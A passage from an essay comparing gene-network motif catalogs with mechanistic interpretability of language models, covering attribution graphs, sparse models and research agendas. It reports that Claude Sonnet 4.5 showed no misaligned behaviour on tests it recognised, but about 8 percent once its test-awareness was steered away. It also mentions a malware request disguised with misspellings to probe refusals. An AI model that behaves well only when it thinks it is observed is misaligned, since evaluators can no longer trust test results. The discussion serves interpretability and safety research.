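C responds only to free B, so the concentration of free B must still reach 20 before C turns on. With 40 extra sites, 20 more units of B are attached to DNA by that point, so the cell needs 40 units in total. If attachment is fast and attached B is diluted at the same rate as free B, the delay is (60/ln 2) · ln[1/(1 − 0.4)], or about 44 minutes. With 160 or more extra sites, free B never reaches the threshold and C never turns on.

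With 40 sites, the loop still responds late to the start of a signal and promptly to its end. A catalog entry would predict the right kind of behavior but the wrong duration. With 160 sites, the entry would get both wrong, even though the arrows inside the loop are the same. Engineers can reduce the problem by placing an insulating stage between a factor and its targets, and Del Vecchio and colleagues proposed designs for one. A biologist studying a natural circuit has to find out how many other targets the factor has.

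Motifs that share members cause a different problem. Suppose two feed-forward loops end at the same gene, and each loop has its own pair of regulators. The catalog entry for one loop specifies what the gene does for each of the four combinations of that loop's two inputs. With both loops, the gene has four inputs, which can combine in 16 ways, and the two entries don't specify what it does when one loop signals it to turn on and the other signals it to stay off. Itzkovitz and colleagues avoided this by rejecting any set of units in which a shared node receives input from more than one unit. In networks where motifs overlap as heavily as they do in *E. coli*, such a rule excludes many ways to divide the network.

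### Modules defined by activity

Jaeger and Monk (2021) argue in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* that biologists should stop using wiring to define modules. They make three objections to structural modules such as motifs. The same wiring can usually produce several behaviors. Adding or removing one connection can change a small network's entire range of behaviors. Some networks with several functions have no separable structure.

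Some researchers propose defining a module by its activity. A dynamical module is a behavior, such as oscillating or switching, that is recognizable within the larger system and stays qualitatively the same across a range of surroundings. Biologists would first describe what the whole system does, divide that behavior into simpler activities, and then ask which genes produce each one. The same genes may take part in more than one activity.

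An invented example shows why dividing a network by its dynamics can work where dividing it by its wiring fails. Gene C represses A, A represses B, and B represses both C and A. If A responds mainly to C, the three genes form a ring of repressors and their activity oscillates. If A responds mainly to B, then A and B repress each other, and the circuit can stay in either of two states. A change in conditions could move the network from one behavior to the other. The network therefore has two dynamical modules, an oscillator and a switch, but they can't be separated by cutting the wiring diagram because A and B belong to both.

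This approach handles context better than a motif catalog does, but it saves less work. Before biologists can divide up a system's behavior, they need a model of the whole system that reproduces it. If each gene is treated as either on or off, a computer can list everything a small network can do by following it from every starting state. A network of 20 genes has about a million starting states, which is easy to handle, but one of 100 genes has about 10³⁰, which is too many to follow. Dynamical modules can organize a whole-network model once it exists, but they don't make it much easier to build one.

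### A model of a whole cell

The best-known model of an entire cell was organized by biological process rather than by motif. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism, copying DNA and making proteins, and built a submodel for each. Many of the constants came from published measurements. The submodels ran separately for one simulated second at a time, then updated a shared record of the cell's contents.

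The model predicted which genes the bacterium needs to survive, and its predictions agreed with experiments for 79 percent of the genes. Calling every gene essential would have scored about as well, since earlier experiments had classified 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes as essential. But the model identified the genes that the bacterium can do without better than chance, and calling every gene essential would identify none of them.

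Karr and colleagues derived the behavior of a whole cell from descriptions of its parts, so this kind of composition is possible. Their parts were processes with measured constants, and they had an explicit rule for how the processes share molecules. Motifs came with neither measured constants nor a rule for combining them. However, the comparison is a little unfair, because *M. genitalium* has very few transcription factors and so offers little for a catalog of transcription motifs to explain.

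For more complicated organisms, even good models of small circuits may not combine into a model of the cell. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* gives an example from its own laboratory, which had measured random variation in one gene's activity to explain why some mutant worms develop a gut and others don't. As the explanation predicted, reducing this variation helped more embryos form gut cells. But none of the group's changes fully restored normal development, and they also had other effects. The essay concludes that such models help explain particular systems but are "largely useless" as building blocks for larger ones.

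The essay also presents the opposing view. Many fields look messy until decades of careful work bring them into order. Rob Phillips's group has explained part of how *E. coli* controls its genes with a single principle. Almost any disturbance to a cell changes the activity of many genes, but most of these changes may not matter. If so, a few core circuits could still explain most of what the cell does.

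So far, the critics are mostly right about whole networks. Motifs made large maps easier to read, and on an engineered chip they revealed the designer's plan. But in cells, the redrawn maps didn't predict how the whole network would respond to a change, and the model that did predict this didn't need motifs. This evidence is stronger against catalogs of wiring patterns than against catalogs of mechanisms, because attempts to combine motifs nearly always left out signs, rates and the rules for how genes combine their inputs. Without these, they couldn't have predicted much behavior even if each motif had been a perfectly separate unit.

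The catalog was still useful on a smaller scale. Researchers in different fields can now use the same name for a feed-forward loop and compare their results. Researchers also used the entries to make predictions about individual circuits that later passed experimental tests, and engineers got designs to build, such as the fast self-repressing circuit. Critics who dismiss the whole program overlook these results. But the results concern small circuits, and the hope for AI is that a catalog would explain very large models.

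### Explaining one prompt

The closest equivalent for language models is an explanation of how a whole model answers a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

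The researchers used a dictionary of 30 million features to build an attribution graph, then grouped related features by hand. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-name features together activate features that promote "Austin".

This account makes specific predictions, and the researchers tested them in the original model:

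- Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features that promote capitals. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

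Replacing the state is the most convincing test because it treats the state as an interchangeable part. The researchers could predict the new answer from what each part does, as composition requires. Other replacements also worked, but places that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, so they may fit the circuit less well.

The researchers' successful predictions came from knowing what the features represent, not from the motif catalog. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which completes a feed-forward loop. In biology, this loop is best known for delaying a signal, but the model computes each word in a single pass through its layers, so there is no ongoing signal to delay.

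Addition shows that composition can extend beyond one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers from 0 to 99, a task with 10,000 possible prompts. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the approximate sum, while others combine the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to the nineties, the answer must be 95. When the researchers considered only features active in addition, they could interpret most of the connections between them without relying on a particular prompt. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5.

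This account of addition is much closer to a catalog entry than a graph for one prompt is, because it covers a whole class of problems. But addition is unusually easy to study, because the researchers knew every possible input and right answer and could plot each feature's activity against the two numbers. It would be harder to do the same for a general ability such as judging whether an argument is sound.

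### What the graphs leave out

The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and even for those, Lindsey and colleagues say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Almost every prompt also involved several mechanisms at once. For example, when the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one path depends on features for Jordan himself, while another promotes sports in general because the prompt contains the word "sport".

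When the method works, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. That is faster than starting a research project from scratch, but studying 1,000 prompts at this rate would still take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. An explanation of one prompt also may not apply to similar prompts. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of them. The model may not always plan, or their dictionary may have lacked the right features.

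A broader test would run one analysis on every US state capital. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* sets out a plan for this on Gemma 2, with measurements of how stable the labels are across prompts. If the same description held for nearly all the states, that would be much better evidence for a reusable catalog entry than the Dallas prompt.

Some of the missing mechanisms are among the most important to include in a catalog. Attribution graphs don't show why attention goes where it does, so they can't explain induction heads, the best-understood recurring circuit in language models. Ameisen and colleagues used a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph had little more than a single arrow, showing that the earlier "Sally" promoted the answer "Sally". It didn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".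 The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II also didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Error nodes can hide even more. In one test, researchers disguised a request for malware with misspellings and random capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its cause. This is a serious gap for safety research, because unusual prompts are often the ones researchers most need to understand.

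The graphs also show only active features, even when the explanation depends on a feature that another one has switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered, researchers have to know that these features would otherwise have been active, which a normal graph doesn't show.

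Finally, the graphs become less reliable over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing a feature in the original model with those in the version of the model that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer. A large explanation built from individually accurate steps can therefore still give a wrong prediction.

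### Combining circuits for different tasks

Researchers can also start with circuits for simple tasks and combine them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied a transformer that performs ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing them. Circuits for similar operations shared many components, and a circuit for one operation could sometimes perform another. The researchers also combined circuits through set operations, such as taking every component in either of two circuits, and used the results to represent more complex abilities.

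This is encouraging, but it's a weaker kind of composition than the Texas replacement. All the circuits came from the same trained network, so combining two of them also restores connections that training had already fitted to each other. The combination could therefore work even if nobody understood either circuit. A stricter test would be to predict what the combination will do from descriptions of the two circuits before running it. The operations were also designed to combine, and it isn't clear how often a language model's tasks divide up so neatly.

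### Which obstacles carry over

Shared parts are a problem in language models too. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph also responds to text about law and government in Texas. That legal meaning doesn't matter when the model names the state capital, but it could be essential in another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a feature's role can therefore change while its meaning stays the same. A catalog entry based on one prompt may be incomplete for another, as with a gene that belongs to two loops.

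Retroactivity applies only partly to neural networks. A neuron doesn't use up the output it receives from an earlier one, so adding a second receiver leaves the first one's input unchanged. In this respect, neural networks are much easier to divide into parts than cells are. But an attention head's weights always add up to one, so any attention given to a new word leaves less for the others. Language models also rescale the activity in a layer according to its overall size, so a very strong feature can weaken the effect of the rest. Either process could change how a circuit behaves even if its own weights stay the same.

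Interference from superposition has no close equivalent in a transcription network, and it makes reading the weights harder. Millions of features share the same limited space, so nearly all of them have some connection to one another, including features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. They then corrected each weight for how often the two features are active together:

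*V*′ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ · E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ]

Here *V*ᵢⱼ is the original weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the features' activities, and E is the average over many texts. If two features are never active together, the corrected weight is zero. More of the remaining connections made sense after this correction.

However, the same formula removes some connections that matter. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction sets the weight between them to zero. The left-facing and right-facing pathways in the dog-head circuit inhibit each other in this way, so a catalog based on the corrected weights could miss part of what makes such a circuit work.

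The dictionary can also split one concept into too many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A program that searched for any one feature would miss the mechanism in some prompts. Grouping features by hand solves this for one graph, but a catalog would need groups that stay the same across thousands of graphs.

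Interpretability researchers are much less short of data than biologists, because they can read every weight. They also have shared tools. For example, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* introduced software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models. They lack a complete list of features, but error nodes show how much is missing for each prompt. Biologists rarely have such a direct measure of what their maps leave out.

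Interpretability experiments are also much faster. Inhibiting a feature takes seconds, whereas deleting a site in a bacterium's DNA can take weeks. This is a good reason to expect interpretability to progress faster than systems biology did. Faster experiments don't make a catalog unnecessary, though, because researchers still need some way to decide in advance which interactions to test. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and testing each pair once would take more than 14,000 years at a thousand tests per second.

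## What research each view recommends

Researchers can't test every interaction in a large model, so they have to choose which ones to test. The best choice depends partly on how much of what they learn about one model will also be true of the next.

Olah and colleagues explained this by imagining a world in which every species had cells made of completely different parts. Biologists there would have little reason to study cells in general, and might concentrate on a few important species. Olah returned to the argument in 2023. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers can build one catalog and use it on every model. If it is mostly false, they should study a handful of important models closely. There may also be a middle case, in which some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch for each model, which would call for a mix of the two approaches.

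The comparisons between models fit the middle case best. The steps of the name circuit were much the same in Pythia models of different sizes, but researchers had to find the heads again in each model. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how to divide the effort.

### If a catalog would scale

A catalog needs common names for its parts. One way to get them is for everyone who studies a model to use the same feature dictionary. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source attribution-graph software that makes this easy. A user names a model and a published dictionary, and the program traces the circuit for any prompt. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work stopped at 2 billion.

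Training the dictionary takes the most computing power, because the dictionary is often much larger than the model it describes. Once somebody has published one, other researchers can trace circuits through a website without a powerful computer. But each model needs its own dictionary, so the names don't automatically carry over to the next model. Sharing a dictionary can also hide how much the results depend on it. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of Llama 3 had only 30 percent of their features in common, so if everyone used the first, their results would agree even where the second would have led to a different answer.

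Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on dictionaries of this kind and then cut back. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it had expected classifiers built from dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The dictionaries also did poorly at making a model forget things. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. That is a reason to keep using them for exploration, but a weaker reason to build a catalog on them.

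A second project is to build automatic detectors for known mechanisms. One simple detector, which tests for induction heads by running a model on repeated random sequences, already works on many models. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried something more general in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They recorded which tokens each attention head attended to while StarCoder2 models completed Java code, treated the records as pictures, and trained an image model to fill in hidden parts. The image model worked almost as well on language models it hadn't seen in training, and it revealed patterns that recurred across many completions.

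The image model could predict from the patterns whether a completion would be correct, with an accuracy of 55 to 70 percent depending on the task. Selective interventions guided by the patterns raised the models' accuracy by 13.6 percent, but too many interventions made performance collapse. A detector like this identifies where a head attends, which is closer to a wiring pattern than to a mechanism. Researchers would still have to find out what each recurring pattern does.

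*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) comes closer to detecting mechanisms. Its program checks how each feature in a graph activates on four or five related prompts, then uses fixed rules to give the feature one of four roles. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" is a detector for that word, while one that peaks just before the word "capital" probably promotes it. The program then groups features with the same role and name.

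Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping facts in Gemma 2. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the first state's features and amplified the second's. When the target was Austin, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states. It worked for 38 with groups made by hand for the Texas prompt, and for none with random features. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the success rate was 73 percent.

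This is the broader test that the Dallas example needed, and the result is encouraging, though the criterion for success was somewhat generous. For each pair, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt did. The comparison with random features is fair because they were tested the same way, but someone using a catalog would want to know the right combination in advance. Intervening on the city, state and capital together was the best choice for only 15 percent of the pairs.

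The rules were also less successful on some other subjects. With the method unchanged, the success rate was 78 percent for naming who wrote the book a character appears in, 42 percent for naming who founded the company that makes a product, and 19 percent for giving a painter's first name. All four tasks have two steps, so a single catalog entry for two-step recall should cover them. Either the entry fits some subjects much better than others, or the grouping rules miss the relevant features more often for some subjects.

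The easiest way to write catalog entries is to study small models and hope the entries apply to large ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) propose building a series of unusually interpretable models, up to GPT-3's level of ability, to guide what researchers look for in the most capable models. They consider it plausible that the same circuit motifs appear at every scale. Their evidence for this is still preliminary, and GPT-3 dates from 2020.

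### If function depends on context

Researchers who expect a circuit's role to change with its surroundings have more reason to disturb the whole network and record what happens. This is more manageable for a single prompt, because most features are inactive, whereas testing every pair among 30 million features looked hopeless. According to Birardi and Paulo, a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. At a thousand tests per second, suppressing 5,000 features one at a time would take five seconds, and suppressing every pair would take about three and a half hours.

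Most of the work is in covering enough prompts, since the results for one may not hold for another. Birardi and Paulo's dataset of 44,596 interventions is a start, though it covers only four kinds of factual question and was designed to test their labels. Backup heads can also hide the effect of removing a single component. Removing pairs would reveal one backup, but a function with three backups could still be missed.

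Another option is to look for structures larger than circuits. Olah compares studying individual circuits to studying tiny veins, and asks whether neural networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. In vision models built with separate branches, similar neurons tended to gather in the same branch, though this broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition. A small experiment suggested that a similar arrangement exists even in networks without branches.

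*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) is an ambitious study of large-scale structure. Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the idea from neuroscience that the brain has many specialized processes and a small shared "workspace" that all of them can read. They looked for an equivalent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by identifying the internal representations that the model is ready to put into words.

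Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer affects what the model goes on to write. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ]

Here *h*_ℓ is the activity at one token in layer ℓ, and *h*_final is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table of how strongly each number in *h*_final responds to a small change in each number in *h*_ℓ. E is the average over token positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J*_ℓ and converting the result to word scores gives a ranked list of words that such activity generally makes the model more likely to produce. The averaging matters because a single prompt would show only how the model uses the activity in that context.

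The words on the list needn't appear in the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model to count to five while introspecting, it only counted, but the list in the middle layers included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few of these word directions can express.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe the main tests in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, and named the franc as the old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents,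 most basic abilities remained intact but flexible reasoning got worse.

These results bear on the problem of composition. If many circuits exchange information in one common format, researchers might be able to study each circuit's connection to the workspace rather than its connections to every other circuit. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-space directions connect more broadly with the model's weights than other directions. The Spanish test also illustrates how context matters, since the model evidently represents the language somewhere else when it only has to continue the text.

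However, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity, and routine processing seems to happen mostly outside it. Reading its contents shows what the model has worked out but not how. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Dehaene and Naccache add that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, unlike the workspace they expect in the brain. In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to Claude.

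A third approach starts from a behavior and works down only as far as necessary. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, so the result said little about how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers then used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activity that represents a concept:

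*v* = *h*(A) − *h*(B),  *h*′ = *h* − *αv*

In the simplest version, A and B are two prompts that differ mainly in the concept, which here is whether the situation looks like a test. Subtracting *v*, scaled by *α*, from the activity *h* makes the model behave as if it were less aware of being tested. With this change, misaligned behavior appeared about 8 percent of the time.

According to the DeepMind team, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and worked at least as well as anything from a feature dictionary. The approach takes little work because nobody has to trace the circuit that recognizes tests, though each behavior needs its own realistic test. The team also acknowledges that it's hard to verify whether a change in behavior comes from reduced awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention.

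Olah has a more general objection to starting from the top. A vision model that recognizes dogs has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before its dog-head detector. A researcher who looks for dog heads in that earlier layer can train a classifier that finds them accurately, and may wrongly conclude that the layer already represents dog heads. In a large model, many things correlate with any plausible hypothesis, so a researcher can easily find support for a wrong one. Studying circuits is slower, but it provides a way to check these hypotheses.

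### Training models with simpler circuits

The dispute about catalogs would matter less if individual circuits were easy to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make them easier to explain by changing how they trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections, so the model had less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

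To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task while the other parts were fixed at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model equally good at predicting code. Removing only the parts in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

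One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

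Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It takes the average of an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far:

depth signal = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A later attention head checks whether the signal exceeds a threshold. In an example with made-up numbers, the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after 10 tokens the signal is 0.2 and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. After 40 tokens the signal is 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one.

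The researchers tested this prediction, and the model failed on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is one of the better signs that researchers can learn about ordinary models by studying sparse ones, although two models can share a weakness without sharing the circuit behind it.

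Gao and colleagues explained three circuits, chosen partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that speed, one person working 220 days a year would need about 450 years to explain a network with 100,000 circuits. Some circuits also remained entangled with the rest of the model. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections in total, but the task used only 9 of them. The parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections, and the researchers thought that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

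The bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of ordinary models, and had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A company therefore couldn't simply replace its best model with a sparse one.

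The researchers suggest connecting a sparse model to an existing one instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained the two with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. They then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Since translating a large model's entire behavior would take too much computation, they propose doing this only for a narrow subject such as deception.

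Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Sparsity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

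### Letting AI systems do the interpreting

If an AI system could explain any circuit quickly, researchers wouldn't need to recognize it from a catalog. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that grouping the features in one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. A language model did it for about 5 cents when the graph had 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents when it had 585.

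The automatic groups seemed about as good as those people made. Another language model read a description of each group and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to it. It succeeded about 82 percent of the time for automatic groups and 67 percent for human groups of similar size. On a second test, which used passages of text instead of features, both kinds of group scored about the same. Both tests measure whether a description fits its group, but a description can fit well without explaining the computation. For arithmetic prompts, the automatic labels were too vague to show the steps researchers already knew about.

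The method did well on a circuit with a known answer. The researchers wrote 100 questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas, in which the model first has to identify a state or country. In 97 of the graphs, the annotator found a group for that intermediate step. People checked the other three and found that the annotator had missed the relevant features in two, while the third had none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

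Open-ended exploration was less productive. A model's ratings narrowed the 1,000 Wikipedia graphs to ten for people to review, and only two were worth presenting: the graphs for the highway prompt described earlier and for a prompt to complete the name of an Academy Award. In the second graph, separate groups of features promoted several competing award categories at once. Nobody examined the other 990 graphs, so the result doesn't show how many interesting circuits the ratings missed. Annotating all 1,000 at 5 cents each would have cost only about $50, so human judgment is now the scarcer resource.

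These annotations don't amount to a catalog, because the annotator makes new groups for each graph. Groups called "Texas" in two different graphs can consist of different features and do different things. Finding out whether a mechanism recurs would still require comparing the groups and testing them.

Automation also raises the question of whether people can trust the AI doing the interpreting. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that people could question and edit models in ordinary language, but warns that a model's explanations of its own reasoning are unreliable and need checking against its internal mechanisms. Olah raised a related worry in 2023, comparing automated interpretability to the four color theorem, which computers have proved in a way that people can't follow. He wrote that there are probably ways to reduce the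 risk of an untrustworthy AI auditor, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He would accept a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts.

### What would count against each approach

| Approach | Main cost | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature dictionaries | Training a large dictionary for each model | A second dictionary for the same model leads to different explanations of its behavior |
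| Automatic detectors | Confirmed examples of each mechanism | In new models, ablation often contradicts the detector's labels |
| Small models as stand-ins | Researchers' time | Large models do the same tasks with mechanisms that small ones lack |
| Whole-network perturbation | Running enough prompts and combinations | Effects on one set of prompts fail to predict effects on similar prompts |
| Large-scale structure | Access to a model's internals and many interventions | Knowing the structure doesn't help predict which abilities an intervention will damage |
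| Starting from a behavior | A realistic test for each behavior | Methods that pass the test fail on newer models or outside the test |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Circuits in sparse models give wrong predictions about ordinary ones |
| AI interpreters | Human checking | Explanations get high scores but fail to predict interventions |

The 30 percent overlap between dictionaries is some evidence against a catalog, although two dictionaries could divide the same concept differently and still support the same explanation. The copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 and helped in Pythia, so a catalog entry can lead to a wrong prediction about a new model even when the mechanism is the same. The sparse models have so far passed the few tests that compare them with ordinary models, but those tests covered very simple tasks.

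Several approaches could also fail for reasons unrelated to catalogs. For instance, if a steering vector stopped working on a newer model, the new model might represent the concept in a different place or in a more complicated way. Neither change would show that the model's circuits have reusable parts.

### Pragmatists and defenders of full understanding

At the start of 2025, the field's main disagreements were less visible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many universities. It covers a broad list of problems, including how to improve the methods and how to apply them to particular goals. In August, a joint review of circuits research appeared on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. Lin (2025) announced it in *Collaborating on Circuits,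 New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, which lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode as contributors. The review covers extensions of attribution graphs, the contributors' perspectives and future directions.

A few months later, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on concrete tasks, and tries the simplest methods first. Its reasons include the persistent errors of feature dictionaries, backup components that confound experiments, and the growing complexity of models that use tools and reason at length. The team still calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want work on it to stop, but it argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical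 tasks.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself, not OpenAI. He compares behavioral experiments to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows what the program is doing. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. His evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. The name circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 in 2022 has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while sparse models now perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that these are new models, not explanations of an existing one.

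The two sides disagree most clearly about how to measure progress. Gao wants to test the explanations themselves, for example by replacing a feature's activity with what its description predicts and checking whether the model still works. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, but takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve. The DeepMind team would judge full reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks, because nobody knows how accurate an explanation must be to be useful.

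Each measure has a weakness. The DeepMind team itself warns that practical tasks can reward shortcuts. For example, a lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that openly admit to lying. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a method has to compete with others that need fewer resources and don't look inside the model, so research that improves understanding without improving the score will tend to disappear. Gao's tests, on the other hand, could reward years of work explaining small models in ways that never help with large ones.

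Critics also question whether full understanding is possible. A reader who replied to Gao argued that a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that might change the answer. If researchers settle for explanations that are usually right, the reader added, it is unclear how their goal differs from the pragmatic one. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether every small region of the data might have its own explanation without there being one for the whole model. A catalog would then contain many accurate entries but no general rule for when to use each.

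Christopher Potts (2025) is more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by people, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. He argues that since biologists haven't given up, AI researchers should be just as ambitious. The comparison with biology supports ambition more than it supports a catalog, because the whole-cell model succeeded using measured processes, without a list of motifs.

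The two groups recommend much of the same work. The reader who doubted that anyone could fully understand a model still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because their results are more likely to apply to future AI systems that differ greatly from today's. Gao proposes using sparse models to study small slices of existing models. The main practical difference is how long each side will wait for results. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. A supporter of the ambitious approach would call a project promising if it might produce useful results after ten years of effort and a great deal of help from AI.
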